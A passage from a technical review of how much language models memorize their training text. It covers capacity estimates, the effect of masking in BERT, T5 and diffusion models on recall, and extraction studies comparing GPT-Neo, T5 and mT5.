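The left side is the information about the training set that the model contains beyond what $P$ already reveals. On the right, $H(X_S\mid P)$ is all the information beyond $P$ in the examples whose source appears once, and $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows and the learner's error approaches the minimum. If noise flips 5% of the bits and the hidden strings are 1,000 bits long, an average example is about 500 bits long and contains about 143 bits of information about the noise. A learner close to the best possible accuracy must keep nearly all of that information.

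The theorem holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model, so a better optimizer can't remove the need to memorize. More data can remove it, because with enough examples every source appears several times, and the learner can compare examples from the same source to work out the true string and discard the noise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds memorization necessary in certain tasks when there is only a single relevant example.

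How far this carries over to real language is uncertain. The sources in the task have nothing in common, whereas real documents share grammar, facts and phrasing. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether such settings generalize to typical datasets. The theorem also concerns information that a model contains, which prompting may not extract. In a related task with synthetic data, simple attacks on small trained classifiers recovered over 97% of the bits of examples that appeared once in training, but that setup differs greatly from a prefix test on a language model.

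### How much a model can store

A model that needs to store details can store only a limited number of them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this limit in bits. A model that assigns probability $p$ to a text can compress it to $-\log_2 p$ bits. The paper defines the information stored about a particular text as how many fewer bits the text takes when compressed with the trained model than with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language.

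For ordinary text, the estimate of how much a model has memorized depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this dependence by training on random strings, which have no grammar or facts to learn. The best guess for an unseen string is uniform, so every bit the model saves in encoding a training string must come from storage. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64\times 11=704$ bits.

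In one study, GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

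Other methods give different estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a frozen model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter using random labels instead of random strings. The figure depends on the task and the training, but all of these estimates are below 4 bits.

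At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Spread over a corpus of a trillion tokens, that is 0.0036 bits per token. Suppose a model that had never seen the text would have a loss of 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, per token. A 50-token passage then takes about 216 bits to store, so the model can hold about 17 million such passages. These contain about 830 million tokens, or 0.08% of the corpus. Storing them would use all of the model's capacity.

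Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text after carefully removing duplicates. As the dataset grew towards the model's capacity, the loss on unseen text got worse. Once the data exceeded capacity, that loss fell quickly and the models retained less about individual texts. This may be because a model without room for every text has to store what the texts have in common. When given 32-token prefixes, the models could complete every sequence from the smallest training sets, but for the largest sets they did no better than on unseen text. Large models may still recite some passages, since real training data contain many that appear far more often than average.

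A model can also learn general patterns before its capacity is full. Eichin and colleagues tracked Pythia 1B's score on a basic grammar test, which first levelled off at around training step 10,000. Much of the model's memorization had developed by then.

### Which texts a model stores

Because the model has so little room, some texts are a much better use of it than others. A passage that takes 216 bits to store needs no more if it appears a thousand times, but storing it lowers the training loss each time. Likewise, the fixed wording of a template needs storing only once to help on every page that uses it. Predictable text takes few extra bits to store because the model already gets most of it right. Training doesn't explicitly compute these tradeoffs, but what models memorize follows much the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues found that extraction increased with the number of copies.

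Repetition within a passage matters even when the passage has no duplicates. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) further trained pretrained models on a million short sequences at a time, from sources such as emails, code and web pages. They left out sequences the models could already reproduce and removed duplicates from the comparison. The sequences the models later memorized were, on average, easier to compress with an ordinary file-compression program. They also had a lower loss before this training, and a single training step reduced that loss by a larger share.

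The researchers then compared memorized sequences with others that had started at a similar loss and responded similarly to one training step. The memorized ones usually shared far more 8-token strings with the rest of the new training data. Among the sequences from mathematical web pages that Pythia 1.4B learned quickly, the memorized ones had a median of 4,700 such matches, while the others had 35. A passage can therefore be unique as a whole but consist largely of repeated pieces.

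Models also reproduce text that seems to be rare. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines long passages that Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, reproduced verbatim. When researchers prompted Comma with prefixes from its training data, 40% of these passages began with 50 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in the data, and 19% began with 50 tokens that occurred only once. The second group may include text with many near-copies, which exact counts miss.

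Comparing models trained with and without a document avoids this problem. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the comparison into a score, which they adapted from Feldman's work on labels. For a document $x$, they define

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[\text{acc}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}[\text{acc}(x)]$$

where $S$ is a random training set and acc is the share of the document's tokens that the model ranks first. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was then in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 300.

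Unusual text scored highest, up to about 0.65, including passages in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages. News reports of specific events came next. Templates scored low, and a stock-options notice that appeared in many versions scored about 0.04. Among documents with near-copies, those with more near-copies tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

This is the opposite of what prefix tests show, because removing one copy of a template makes no difference when hundreds remain. The training conditions also favored rare text. Each model went through its data 60 times, so it saw even a document with only one copy 60 times, and its accuracy on unseen text began to fall at around the fifth pass.

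Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to much larger models in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They compared versions of four open models from before and after a late stage of training on code, giving each version the opening line of a function and some preceding code. On one set of Python functions, OLMo 3 32B reproduced 1.2% almost verbatim before this stage and 1.6% after it. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the later version but not the earlier one. Across models and programming languages, this counterfactual rate was between 0.3% and 1.0%.

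The models also reproduced what some functions did without reproducing their wording. Meeus and colleagues had an AI coding agent run the original and generated functions on the same inputs and compare the results. For 0.3% to 3.4% of functions, only the later version wrote code that behaved like the original but looked different. The training data tended to contain many functions that did similar things but were worded differently, whereas for functions reproduced almost verbatim, it tended to contain near-copies of the text.

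The later versions had also trained on a lot of other code, so some of the difference may reflect better programming skills. Some of the functions had been in the earlier version's training data, which would hide part of the memorization.

### Whether exact recall helps on new text

A skeptic could accept both theorems and still doubt that memorizing long passages is useful. The exact wording may never appear again, and the results on code suggest that a model can keep the content of a text without its wording.

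Borkar and colleagues predicted which sequences a model would memorize, removed the 10% most likely to be memorized, and repeated the training. This cut the memorization rate for code from 3.72% to 1.87% and eliminated memorization for general web text and books. The model's perplexity on unseen text from the same source, a measure of how poorly it predicts, rose by at most 1.6%. However, the model already had its general knowledge before this training, so removing the same kind of text from pretraining might worsen its predictions more.

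*Apertus* (2025) trained two language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a loss that skips some tokens. Neither model showed verbatim recall of test passages, even after 128 exposures. Large models can evidently learn without reciting text repeated this often, but this result alone doesn't show whether the modified loss made their predictions worse.

Storing a passage exactly can help a model predict new text, because people quote, republish and copy passages. Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on one document improved predictions on an unseen one. For most unseen documents, no single training document made a noticeable difference. The largest effects were between near-copies. In one case, two websites had published almost the same news report about Pope Benedict XVI, and training on one version raised accuracy on the other by 12 percentage points. Documents with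 very high memorization scores helped less with unseen documents, often because their text was low-quality and the models could learn it only by storing it. This fits Feldman's account, in which learners store useless rare examples along with useful ones.

Rare details can also be useful outside the passage they came from. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. This argument supports storing a name, a number or an unusual phrase rather than a page of prose. Reciting a long passage helps mainly when new text repeats it, so a developer who tests a model only on text with no copies in the training data would see little benefit from it.

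## What masking changes: which tokens are scored and what the model can see

Memorizing a passage lowers the training loss of both masked-word and next-token models, but masking tends to slow memorization. Each pass scores fewer of the passage's tokens, and the model can often infer a hidden word from the surrounding text, so memorizing the word reduces the loss by less. Masked training also gives a model little practice at continuing a passage when all the later text is hidden, which is what a prefix test measures.

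### How many tokens each pass scores

Next-token training scores nearly every token on every pass, whereas BERT and T5 score about 15%. If each pass hides a new random 15%, the chance that $n$ passes never score a given token is $0.85^n$. The chance that they score every token of an $m$-token passage at least once is

$$(1-0.85^n)^m$$

For a 50-token passage this gives:

| Passes | Chance that a given token has never been scored | Average number of unscored tokens | Chance that all 50 have been scored |
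|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 42.5 | $6\times10^{-42}$ |
| 10 | 20% | 9.8 | 0.002% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 0.4 | 68% |
| 40 | 0.15% | 0.08 | 93% |

After ten passes over a 50-token text, a next-token model has made ten scored predictions of each token. A masked model has made 1.5 per token on average, and none for about ten of the 50 tokens. In BERT, only 13.5% of tokens are both scored and hidden on a given pass, because Devlin and colleagues left a tenth of the chosen tokens unchanged. In those cases the correct token was already in the input, so recall could add little.

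A model may still predict an unscored token correctly, either because the token is easy to guess or because it was masked in another copy of the passage. But a single scored prediction is rarely enough for a model to memorize a token, so the table understates how many passes exact recall would take.

Masked-word training averages the loss over only the scored tokens, so in a batch of a given length, each scored token has about 6.7 times the weight it would have in next-token training. Over many passes, each token's total weight is about the same under both methods. The difference in weighting matters most for passages with few copies in the training data, where masking gives some tokens one or two large updates and others none.

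Higher masking rates narrow the gap. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that no single rate was best for every task, and that larger models tended to benefit from higher rates. At 40%, the rate they used in most of their experiments, ten passes have a 74% chance of scoring every token of a 50-token passage. Masked diffusion training draws a new rate between 0 and 1 each time, so it scores half the tokens on average, and the chance after ten passes rises to about 96%. Poor coverage therefore mainly affects BERT and T5.

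Scoring few tokens also slows down everything else a model learns. In *What happened to BERT & T5?*, former Google Brain researcher Yi Tay describes the problem as less "loss exposure", meaning that the model processes the whole passage but learns from only a small part of it. Tay concludes that masked objectives are at a large disadvantage for a given amount of computation, and that developers should use them mostly as a supplement to next-token prediction.

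Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found results that partly fit this view. They trained next-token and masked models on the same text in the same order. The next-token models did better on classification and question answering until about step 10,000 of 42,000. After that, the masked models tended to catch up and often overtook them.

Comparisons of memorization between next-word and masked-word models therefore depend on whether researchers match the number of passes through the text or the number of scored predictions. With an equal number of passes, the masked-word model has had fewer scored predictions on each passage. With an equal number of scored predictions, a model that masks 15% of tokens has gone through the text nearly seven times as often.

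### Text on both sides of the gap

Memorizing a sentence can only remove the loss that remains after the model's best guess from context. Suppose a model that has never seen the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." gives "inviting" a probability of 2% after "Thank you for", but 60% when it can also see "me to your party". Memorizing the sentence would remove 3.9 nats of loss on that word in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The gradient on the word's raw score would also be smaller in the second case, at 0.4 instead of 0.98, so the update towards the memorized answer would be weaker.

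This holds in general, because extra context cannot make the best possible prediction worse on average:

$$H(x_i \mid \text{left},\text{right}) \le H(x_i \mid \text{left})$$

Here $H$ is the average loss of an ideal predictor given the text after the bar. For example, a next-token model has to predict a person's name the first time it occurs in a document without seeing it elsewhere, while a masked model can often copy the name from a later sentence.

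The inequality assumes that the masked model sees everything to the left of the gap. At BERT's masking rate, a few of those words are missing, which usually matters little. At the high rates sometimes sampled in masked diffusion training, the model may see much less than a next-token model would, which makes guessing harder rather than easier.

Later text also doesn't help a model predict details that nobody could infer. For example, the best guess at one hidden digit of an unfamiliar phone number has a loss of 2.3 nats under either objective. Two-sided context therefore reduces the benefit of memorizing ordinary prose much more than the benefit of memorizing a phone number or a password.

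It is uncertain how much this slows storage in practice. Switching from GPT-style to BERT-style training changes both the visible context and the number of scored tokens, so a simple comparison of the two styles can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Reciting a passage from its beginning

Next-token training hides everything after each token it scores, which is exactly the condition for reciting a continuation.

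BERT's training almost never hides a long run of tokens at the end of a sequence. The chance that a pass hides all of the last $k$ tokens is $0.15^k$, which is about one in 13,000 for five tokens and $6\times10^{-42}$ for 50. BERT also predicts each hidden token separately, so its predictions for neighboring tokens may not fit together.

T5's decoder writes tokens in order, but only in short runs. T5's developers first chose the tokens to hide one at a time, so most runs contained a single token. They then tried hiding whole runs and found that an average length of three worked slightly better on most of their non-translation tests. In a 500-token sequence, the code always hides 75 tokens, which it splits at random into 25 runs. All possible splits are equally likely, so about a third of the runs are one token long and about 2% have ten tokens or more. A run of 50 tokens would occur less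 than once in $10^{16}$ sequences.

Even within a hidden run, T5's task is usually easier than continuing a prefix, because the encoder can see the text after the gap. The exception is the last hidden run, which has no visible text after it. According to the chip company Cerebras, which publishes its own version of the masking function, visible and hidden runs alternate, starting with a visible one. Since there are equally many of each, every sequence ends with a hidden run. The model has to continue the text there as it would a prefix, but only for three tokens on average.

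Some T5 models later received much more training in continuing text. According to Tay, Flan-T5, a version that follows instructions, was built on a model trained first on a trillion tokens of span corruption and then on 100 billion tokens in which the encoder received the start of a passage and the decoder generated the rest. A prefix test on such a model measures the effect of both stages.

Masked diffusion training is somewhere in between. If the masking rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of hiding all of the last $k$ tokens is

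$$\int_0^1 t^k\,dt = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

For 50 tokens that is about 2%, far more than for BERT. However, it happens mostly when the rate is close to 100% (98% on average), which would leave only about one token of a 50-token prefix visible. The chance of getting the exact setup of a prefix test, with 50 visible tokens followed by 50 hidden ones, is about $10^{-31}$.

A network can handle a pattern of gaps it never saw in training because it learns from many related patterns. But practice with heavy masking seems to matter for writing text. In *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model on mathematics problems, using different ranges of masking rates. With rates kept between 45% and 55%, the model solved 73.8% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It solved 76.8% with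 the full range of rates and 78.5% with rates between 50% and 100%. The researchers suggest that a model trained mainly on half-masked text comes to depend on the visible half. Reciting a passage is a different task from solving a problem, but both require the model to start with little of the answer visible.

### Reused masks and fresh masks

The coverage figures assume a fresh mask on each pass, but the original BERT was trained with reused masks. Its developers prepared ten masked versions of each sequence in advance and went through the data about 40 times, so each version appeared about four times. RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design, was trained with a new mask each time a sequence appeared.

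Ten masks leave about 20% of the tokens unscored, no matter how often the developer reuses the masks. The chance that training scores all 50 tokens of a passage is therefore 0.002% with ten reused masks, compared with 93% with 40 fresh ones. (Copies of the passage elsewhere in the data get their own masks, which raises these chances.) But reuse makes the tokens that BERT did score easier to memorize. The model has to give the same answer in exactly the same context four times, so it can learn to associate that pattern of gaps with the missing words.

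When masks are redrawn on each pass, the model sees a different context for a given token almost every time. Next-token training uses the same 50 contexts for a 50-token passage on each pass, apart from any text before the passage. In masked training, any of $2^{49}$ combinations of the other 49 tokens could be visible when the model predicts a token. A model that has learned to recall a word from one pattern of gaps may not recall it from another, so memorizing the passage takes longer.

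Masking different tokens each time the model sees a passage only delays memorization, because the correct token at each position never changes. The visible tokens nearly always identify the passage, so what the model learns under one mask helps it predict the tokens hidden by the next.

T5's developers tested the effect of repeating training data, though they noted that random masking might keep the model from training on exactly the same example twice. They trained each model on 34 billion tokens drawn from progressively smaller datasets, the smallest of which had 8 million tokens and was repeated 4,096 times. Training loss was lower with smaller datasets, which they took as a possible sign of memorization. The score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, barely changed with 64 repeats (82.9, compared with 83.3 without repetition) but fell to 76.3 with 4,096. The experiment didn't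 test verbatim recall, but it showed that fresh masks didn't stop the model from fitting its training data too closely.

### A built-in penalty for confident guesses

Heavy masking could also discourage memorization by hiding too much text for the model to work out the missing words. A confident guess is then usually wrong, and the loss penalizes it. Huang and Mirzasoleiman analyze this effect in a simple artificial task.

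Each example in the task is a string of random bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$, followed by the product of $k$ of them. The same $k$ positions count in every example, and the model has to discover which ones they are. Training hides each bit, including the product, with probability $t$. If exactly one of these $k+1$ related bits is hidden, the visible ones determine it. The researchers call this the signal regime. In all other cases, the visible bits contain no information about the hidden ones, and the best prediction is 0, halfway between the two possible values. This is the noise regime. Leaving out some weights, the loss then splits in two:

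$$L \approx P_S\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(f-f^*)^2\big] + P_N\,\mathbb{E}_N\big[f^2\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $f^*$ is the best output when the answer can be worked out, and $P_S$ and $P_N$ are the shares of masks in the signal and noise regimes. The second term grows whenever the model gives a confident answer that the visible bits don't support. It works like a regularizer, a penalty that developers add to a loss to prevent overfitting, but here it comes from the masking. If $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $P_S$ is $1/(k+2)$, so with $k=6$, seven out of eight masks are in the noise regime.

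The proof uses squared error and a two-layer network, and the researchers derive a similar split for cross-entropy loss. They also trained a small GPT-style network on strings of 20 bits with $k=6$. When they trained it only to predict the product, it soon memorized the answers to all the training examples, but it did no better than chance on new ones until it learned the rule much later. With masked diffusion training and masking rates of up to 20% or 30%, accuracy on the training examples and on new ones rose almost together.

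This result is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem, because the comparison was with a model that predicted only the final product, not with next-token prediction. Next-token training would also have scored the model on the 20 random bits and penalized confident guesses about them.

The penalty also depends on the hidden bits being unpredictable from the visible ones. They are unpredictable on average over all possible strings, but a finite training set may contain only one string that matches the visible bits. A model could then lower its loss by recalling the rest. The visible words usually identify a long passage of real text, so the penalty should discourage recall mainly when very little text is visible or when many training passages share the visible words.

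In their experiments on real text, Huang and Mirzasoleiman measured loss on unseen text, not recall. They trained 50-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, each with a different narrow range of masking rates. The best ranges, near 50%, gave a loss of 3.62, compared with 3.88 for the full range. Rates close to 0% or 100% did worse than the full range. The researchers argue that at very low rates the missing words are too easy to restore, and at very high rates there is too little context to learn from.

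They found a similar benefit when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch with masking rates of 45% to 55%. After 15,000 steps, it scored 43.0% on a test of easy science questions, compared with 34.2% for the full range. The researchers reason that the narrower range helps because the full range penalizes the model too much. If they are right, a developer who adopts the narrower range for better performance may also weaken any protection the penalty gives against memorization.

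### Masked training as a form of memory

A masked model that has stored its training data behaves like an associative memory, a system that retrieves a complete pattern from part of it. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (Elgorni and Lucibello, 2026) studies a version simple enough to solve mathematically. The network has a single layer and trains on $M$ random binary sequences of length $L$ with the masked diffusion loss. The sequences have no grammar or other structure, so the network can only memorize them. The researchers then hide part of a training sequence and calculate how much of it the network restores.

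The result depends on the ratio $M/L$, called the load, and on how much of the sequence is visible. At low loads, the network restores most of a sequence from a small visible part. As the load rises, the stored sequences interfere with one another and the network makes more errors.

Restoring every symbol is much harder than restoring most of them. If the network fills the gaps one at a time, a single error anywhere means that it has failed to reproduce the sequence. Elgorni and Lucibello bound the chance of failure by adding up the error rates for all the hidden symbols. They show that the chance of perfect recall is at least $1-\delta$ if, up to a constant factor,

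$$M \lesssim \frac{L}{\log(L/\delta)}$$

The number of sequences the network is guaranteed to recall perfectly therefore grows slightly more slowly than their length. The derivation doesn't rule out perfect recall of more sequences.

The analysis also shows that penalizing overconfidence does not prevent recall. When random masking leaves only a few symbols visible, they match several stored sequences, so unlimited confidence would raise the loss. As a result, this network's loss has a single best set of weights even without added regularization, unlike next-token loss on a unique passage, which has no minimum that a model can reach. The network still memorizes its training sequences at that optimum.

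Real data, unlike random bits, have structure that a model can learn instead of memorizing each example. But the single-layer network also stored real images. After training on 78 handwritten digits, it could restore the bottom half of each one with only a few wrong pixels.

Elgorni and Lucibello also trained full-sized masked diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with each image represented as 3,072 tokens. Heavy masking did not prevent the models trained on smaller subsets from memorizing images. They could closely rebuild a training image from 5% of its tokens, and some of the images they generated from scratch were nearly identical to training images. The share of these near-copies fell as the training set grew.

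### When a masked text model starts to copy

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) measured when a model trained on text starts copying its training data. They trained MD4, a masked diffusion model with about 165 million parameters, on text8, a dataset of Wikipedia text, with each character as a token. The training sets ranged from 64 to 1,024 sequences of 256 characters. Even the largest set had only about one character for every 600 parameters, so the model had plenty of room to store everything.

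At regular points in training, the researchers generated 1,024 samples and compared each one with the most similar training sequence, counting the positions where the characters matched. At first the model improved on unseen text and wrote new sequences. After a certain number of steps, it began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of its training text, and its loss on unseen text rose sharply. The number of steps before this happened grew in proportion to the size of the training set:

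$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \propto P$$

where $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ is the step at which copying starts and $P$ is the number of training sequences. With a fixed batch size, doubling the dataset halves how often each sequence comes up. The result therefore means that copying started after roughly the same number of passes, whatever the size of the dataset. Sequences in larger datasets simply took longer to build up the same exposure count.

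Favero and colleagues found the same pattern in image models and offer a theoretical explanation. In a simplified model called kernel regression, the time needed to learn the overall shape of the data doesn't depend on the number of examples. The time needed to learn the details of a particular example grows at least in proportion to that number, because each example makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. The model therefore learns general patterns first, and takes longer to start copying examples as the dataset grows. The theory covers data with continuous values and added noise, such as images. For masked text, the only evidence for the rule is the experiment.

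The researchers recommend stopping training before copying starts, at a point that depends on the size of the dataset. A large language model that makes only a few passes over trillions of tokens would normally stop well before that point for most of its text. But the experiment repeated every sequence equally often, whereas some passages appear thousands of times in web data. Such a passage could reach the number of exposures needed for copying while the rest of the data is still far from it. The experiment also didn't include a next-token model trained on the same sequences, so it doesn't measure how much masking delays copying.

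## What GPT-style, T5 and BERT models have been found to retain

In most tests of finished models, GPT-style models reproduce far more of their training text than T5 or BERT, but the tests differ so much that it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the training objective. When researchers compared two models of similar size trained on the same multilingual text, the T5-style model restored slightly more passages exactly in two of three settings.

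### From GPT-2 to GPT-Neo

Early evidence came from GPT-2, a next-token model that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors had GPT-2 generate text, picked out the samples that looked most likely to be memorized, and identified about 600 training passages by hand. This showed that a large model could recite training text after only a few passes over its data. The study gave little idea of how much GPT-2 had memorized, because the researchers could find only passages the model happened to generate.

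Carlini and colleagues got a better estimate in 2022 by starting from the training data. They ran the prefix test on four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, using passages from the Pile, the models' training corpus. Testing every passage would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they tested samples.

Heavily copied passages make up so little of the corpus that a random sample would have contained hardly any. The researchers therefore sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies, such as 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each band. They repeated this for different passage lengths up to 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 passages. Heavily copied text is greatly overrepresented in this sample, so the results are useful for comparing models and numbers of copies but don't indicate what share of the whole corpus a model can recite.

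Each tenfold increase in GPT-Neo's parameters raised the share of passages it completed exactly by 19 percentage points. Among the GPT-2 models used as a control, larger models did no better than smaller ones. One of them had scored 6%, compared with GPT-Neo's 40%. GPT-Neo's gains with size therefore came from memorization rather than better guessing.

A larger model doesn't reproduce everything that a smaller one does, though. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 14,792 of the passages, but it missed 293 of the 4,812 that the 125-million-parameter model reproduced. Only the smallest model reproduced a conference announcement in which "United Kingdom" was missing its last letter. The two largest models failed on this passage because they corrected the typo.

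The share of passages reproduced also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, though the largest model reproduced some that occurred just twice, most of them easy to complete. It also failed to reproduce some passages with thousands of copies, often because its output differed by a few unimportant characters.

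Prompt length had a similar effect. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix, so a test with short prefixes misses a lot of memorized text. Some of the increase may come from longer prompts making passages easier to guess, since GPT-2 also did nearly twice as well on 1,000-token passages as on 100-token ones.

The researchers also drew passages completely at random to estimate how much ordinary training text the models had memorized. Given 950-token prefixes, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of these passages, the smallest 4%, and the largest GPT-2 model 2%. The researchers concluded that the largest GPT-Neo model could recite at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 could not.

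Even these figures leave out some recitation, because the test counts only one continuation of each prefix as correct. In one experiment on passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. The difference comes from outputs in which the model recited a different document that contained the same prefix.

### T5's much lower score

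Carlini and colleagues then ran a fill-in test on T5 models with 77 million to 11 billion parameters. Larger T5 models restored more passages, as with GPT-Neo, but the rates were about a tenth as high. The researchers compared two models of similar size on passages with 100 copies:

| | GPT-Neo 2.7B | T5-XL (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | C4, a filtered set of English web pages |
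| Visible part of a 200-token passage | The first 150 tokens | 170 tokens, on both sides of most gaps |
| Tokens to restore | The last 50 | 30, scattered at random |
| Passages restored exactly | 53.6% | 3.5% |

T5 did much worse even though it had fewer tokens to restore and more text to work from, which made its task easier in that respect. If the two models differed only in how they were tested, the true gap in memorization would probably be larger than the measured one.

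Other factors probably exaggerate the difference between the two models. GPT-Neo's test hides text in the same way as its training did, but T5's test uses a random pattern of 30 gaps that T5 almost certainly never saw for that passage. Also, when each model has seen a passage 100 times, GPT-Neo has been scored on predicting each token 100 times, and T5 only about 15 times.

The training texts may matter even more. The Pile includes a lot of source code, and code snippets and software licences were among the passages that GPT-Neo models of every size reproduced. Carlini and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter next-token model trained on C4, the same corpus as T5. It completed 3.6% of passages with fewer than 35 copies. Next-token training on C4 can therefore also produce low rates, although this figure isn't directly comparable with T5's 3.5% for 100 copies. In another experiment,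 a 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, so a large gap can arise even when both models are trained by next-token prediction. The two families' training data overlapped but were not identical.

Requiring every token to be correct also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors were independent and all tokens equally hard, T5 would need 89% accuracy per token to restore 3.5% of passages with 30 gaps, and GPT-Neo would need 98.8% to complete 53.6% of passages with 50 hidden tokens. Under these assumptions, a difference of ten percentage points per token becomes a fifteenfold difference in passages, although real errors tend to cluster in particular passages.

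Testing only one pattern of gaps per passage has little effect on the average over thousands of passages, but the share of passages that T5 could restore under at least one pattern is probably higher than 3.5%.

T5's results also didn't rise steadily with repetition. The models restored at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196 copies, a difference too large to be due to chance. Most passages in the first group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict. The paper gives no unseen-text control for T5 like the one for GPT-Neo, so some of T5's successes may be good guesses. Removing them would lower T5's rate and widen its gap with GPT-Neo.

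### Two models trained on the same multilingual text

A later study, *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), removed two of these differences. It tested mT5, a multilingual version of T5, and mGPT-101, a next-token model. Both used the same vocabulary and were trained on mC4, a web corpus covering about 100 languages. The study sampled up to 50,000 passages in each of 95 languages and had each model produce 15 tokens per passage. mGPT-101 produced the last 15 tokens, while mT5 filled in several short gaps that totaled 15 tokens.

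| Model | Parameters | 50-token passages | 100-token passages | 150-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | 560 million | 0.22% | 0.42% | 0.56% |
| mT5-small | 300 million | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| mT5-base | 580 million | 0.07% | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| mT5-large | 1.2 billion | 0.02% | 0.23% | 0.49% |

mGPT-101 and mT5-base are the closest in size. mGPT-101, the next-token model, restored three times as many of the shortest passages, but mT5-base did better on the longer ones. Neither result resembles the fifteenfold gap between GPT-Neo and T5.

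The number of hidden tokens stayed at 15, so the share of the passage hidden from mT5 fell from 30% to 10% as passages got longer, compared with about 15% in training. The task was therefore harder than in training for the shortest passages and easier for the longest, which could explain why mT5's results improved so steeply.

The study also had no unseen-text control, and 15 tokens is short enough for guessing to affect the results. The models' average loss suggests that guessing did affect them. On 150-token passages, mT5-base had a loss of about 2.1 nats per hidden token and mGPT-101 about 2.7. On 50-token passages, mGPT-101 had the slightly lower loss. At all three lengths, the model with the lower average loss also restored more passages exactly. Since the models restored fewer than 1% of the passages, these averages mostly reflect how predictable the hidden tokens were. mT5-base may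 have done better on longer passages simply because it had text on both sides of the gaps.

The weaker result for mT5-large is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues found that it more often produced broken text when filling gaps, and they suspect that this lowered its score. A model can fail a fill-in test on a passage it has stored because it is bad at filling gaps.

The amount of training data per language explained little of the variation in memorization. In mGPT-101, languages with less training text tended to have somewhat higher memorization rates than closely related languages with more. The mT5 models showed no such consistent pattern.

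### Next-token and masked training side by side

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained both next-word and masked-word models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They used a corpus of 103 million tokens, which they repeated many times, and another of 39 billion tokens. They hid 15% of the tokens when training the masked-word models.

The researchers counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first given its context. They measured how many passes over the training data a model took to memorize a given share of the tokens, such as 90%. With next-token prediction, larger models generally took fewer passes. With masked-token prediction, larger models also reached high shares sooner, but smaller models were sometimes faster to reach shares below about 60% to 70%. On the larger corpus, where many passes were impractical, the researchers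 instead measured accuracy on the current batch. Larger models reached each level of accuracy in fewer updates under both objectives.

Larger models also predicted more of the training tokens correctly before their loss on unseen text began to rise. This happened with both next-word and masked-word pretraining, so masking doesn't remove the effect of model size.

As the researchers acknowledge, these results measure only accuracy on the training text, so they include words that a model could guess without having seen the passage. They don't show how much text either kind of model could recite. On the larger corpus, a model has had little chance to store the current batch, so its accuracy there must come mostly from general knowledge. A model can also predict single tokens with high accuracy but recall very little text exactly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via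 Infilling* (2026), for example, a masked diffusion model restored 56% of randomly hidden tokens but only 0.37% of passages in full.

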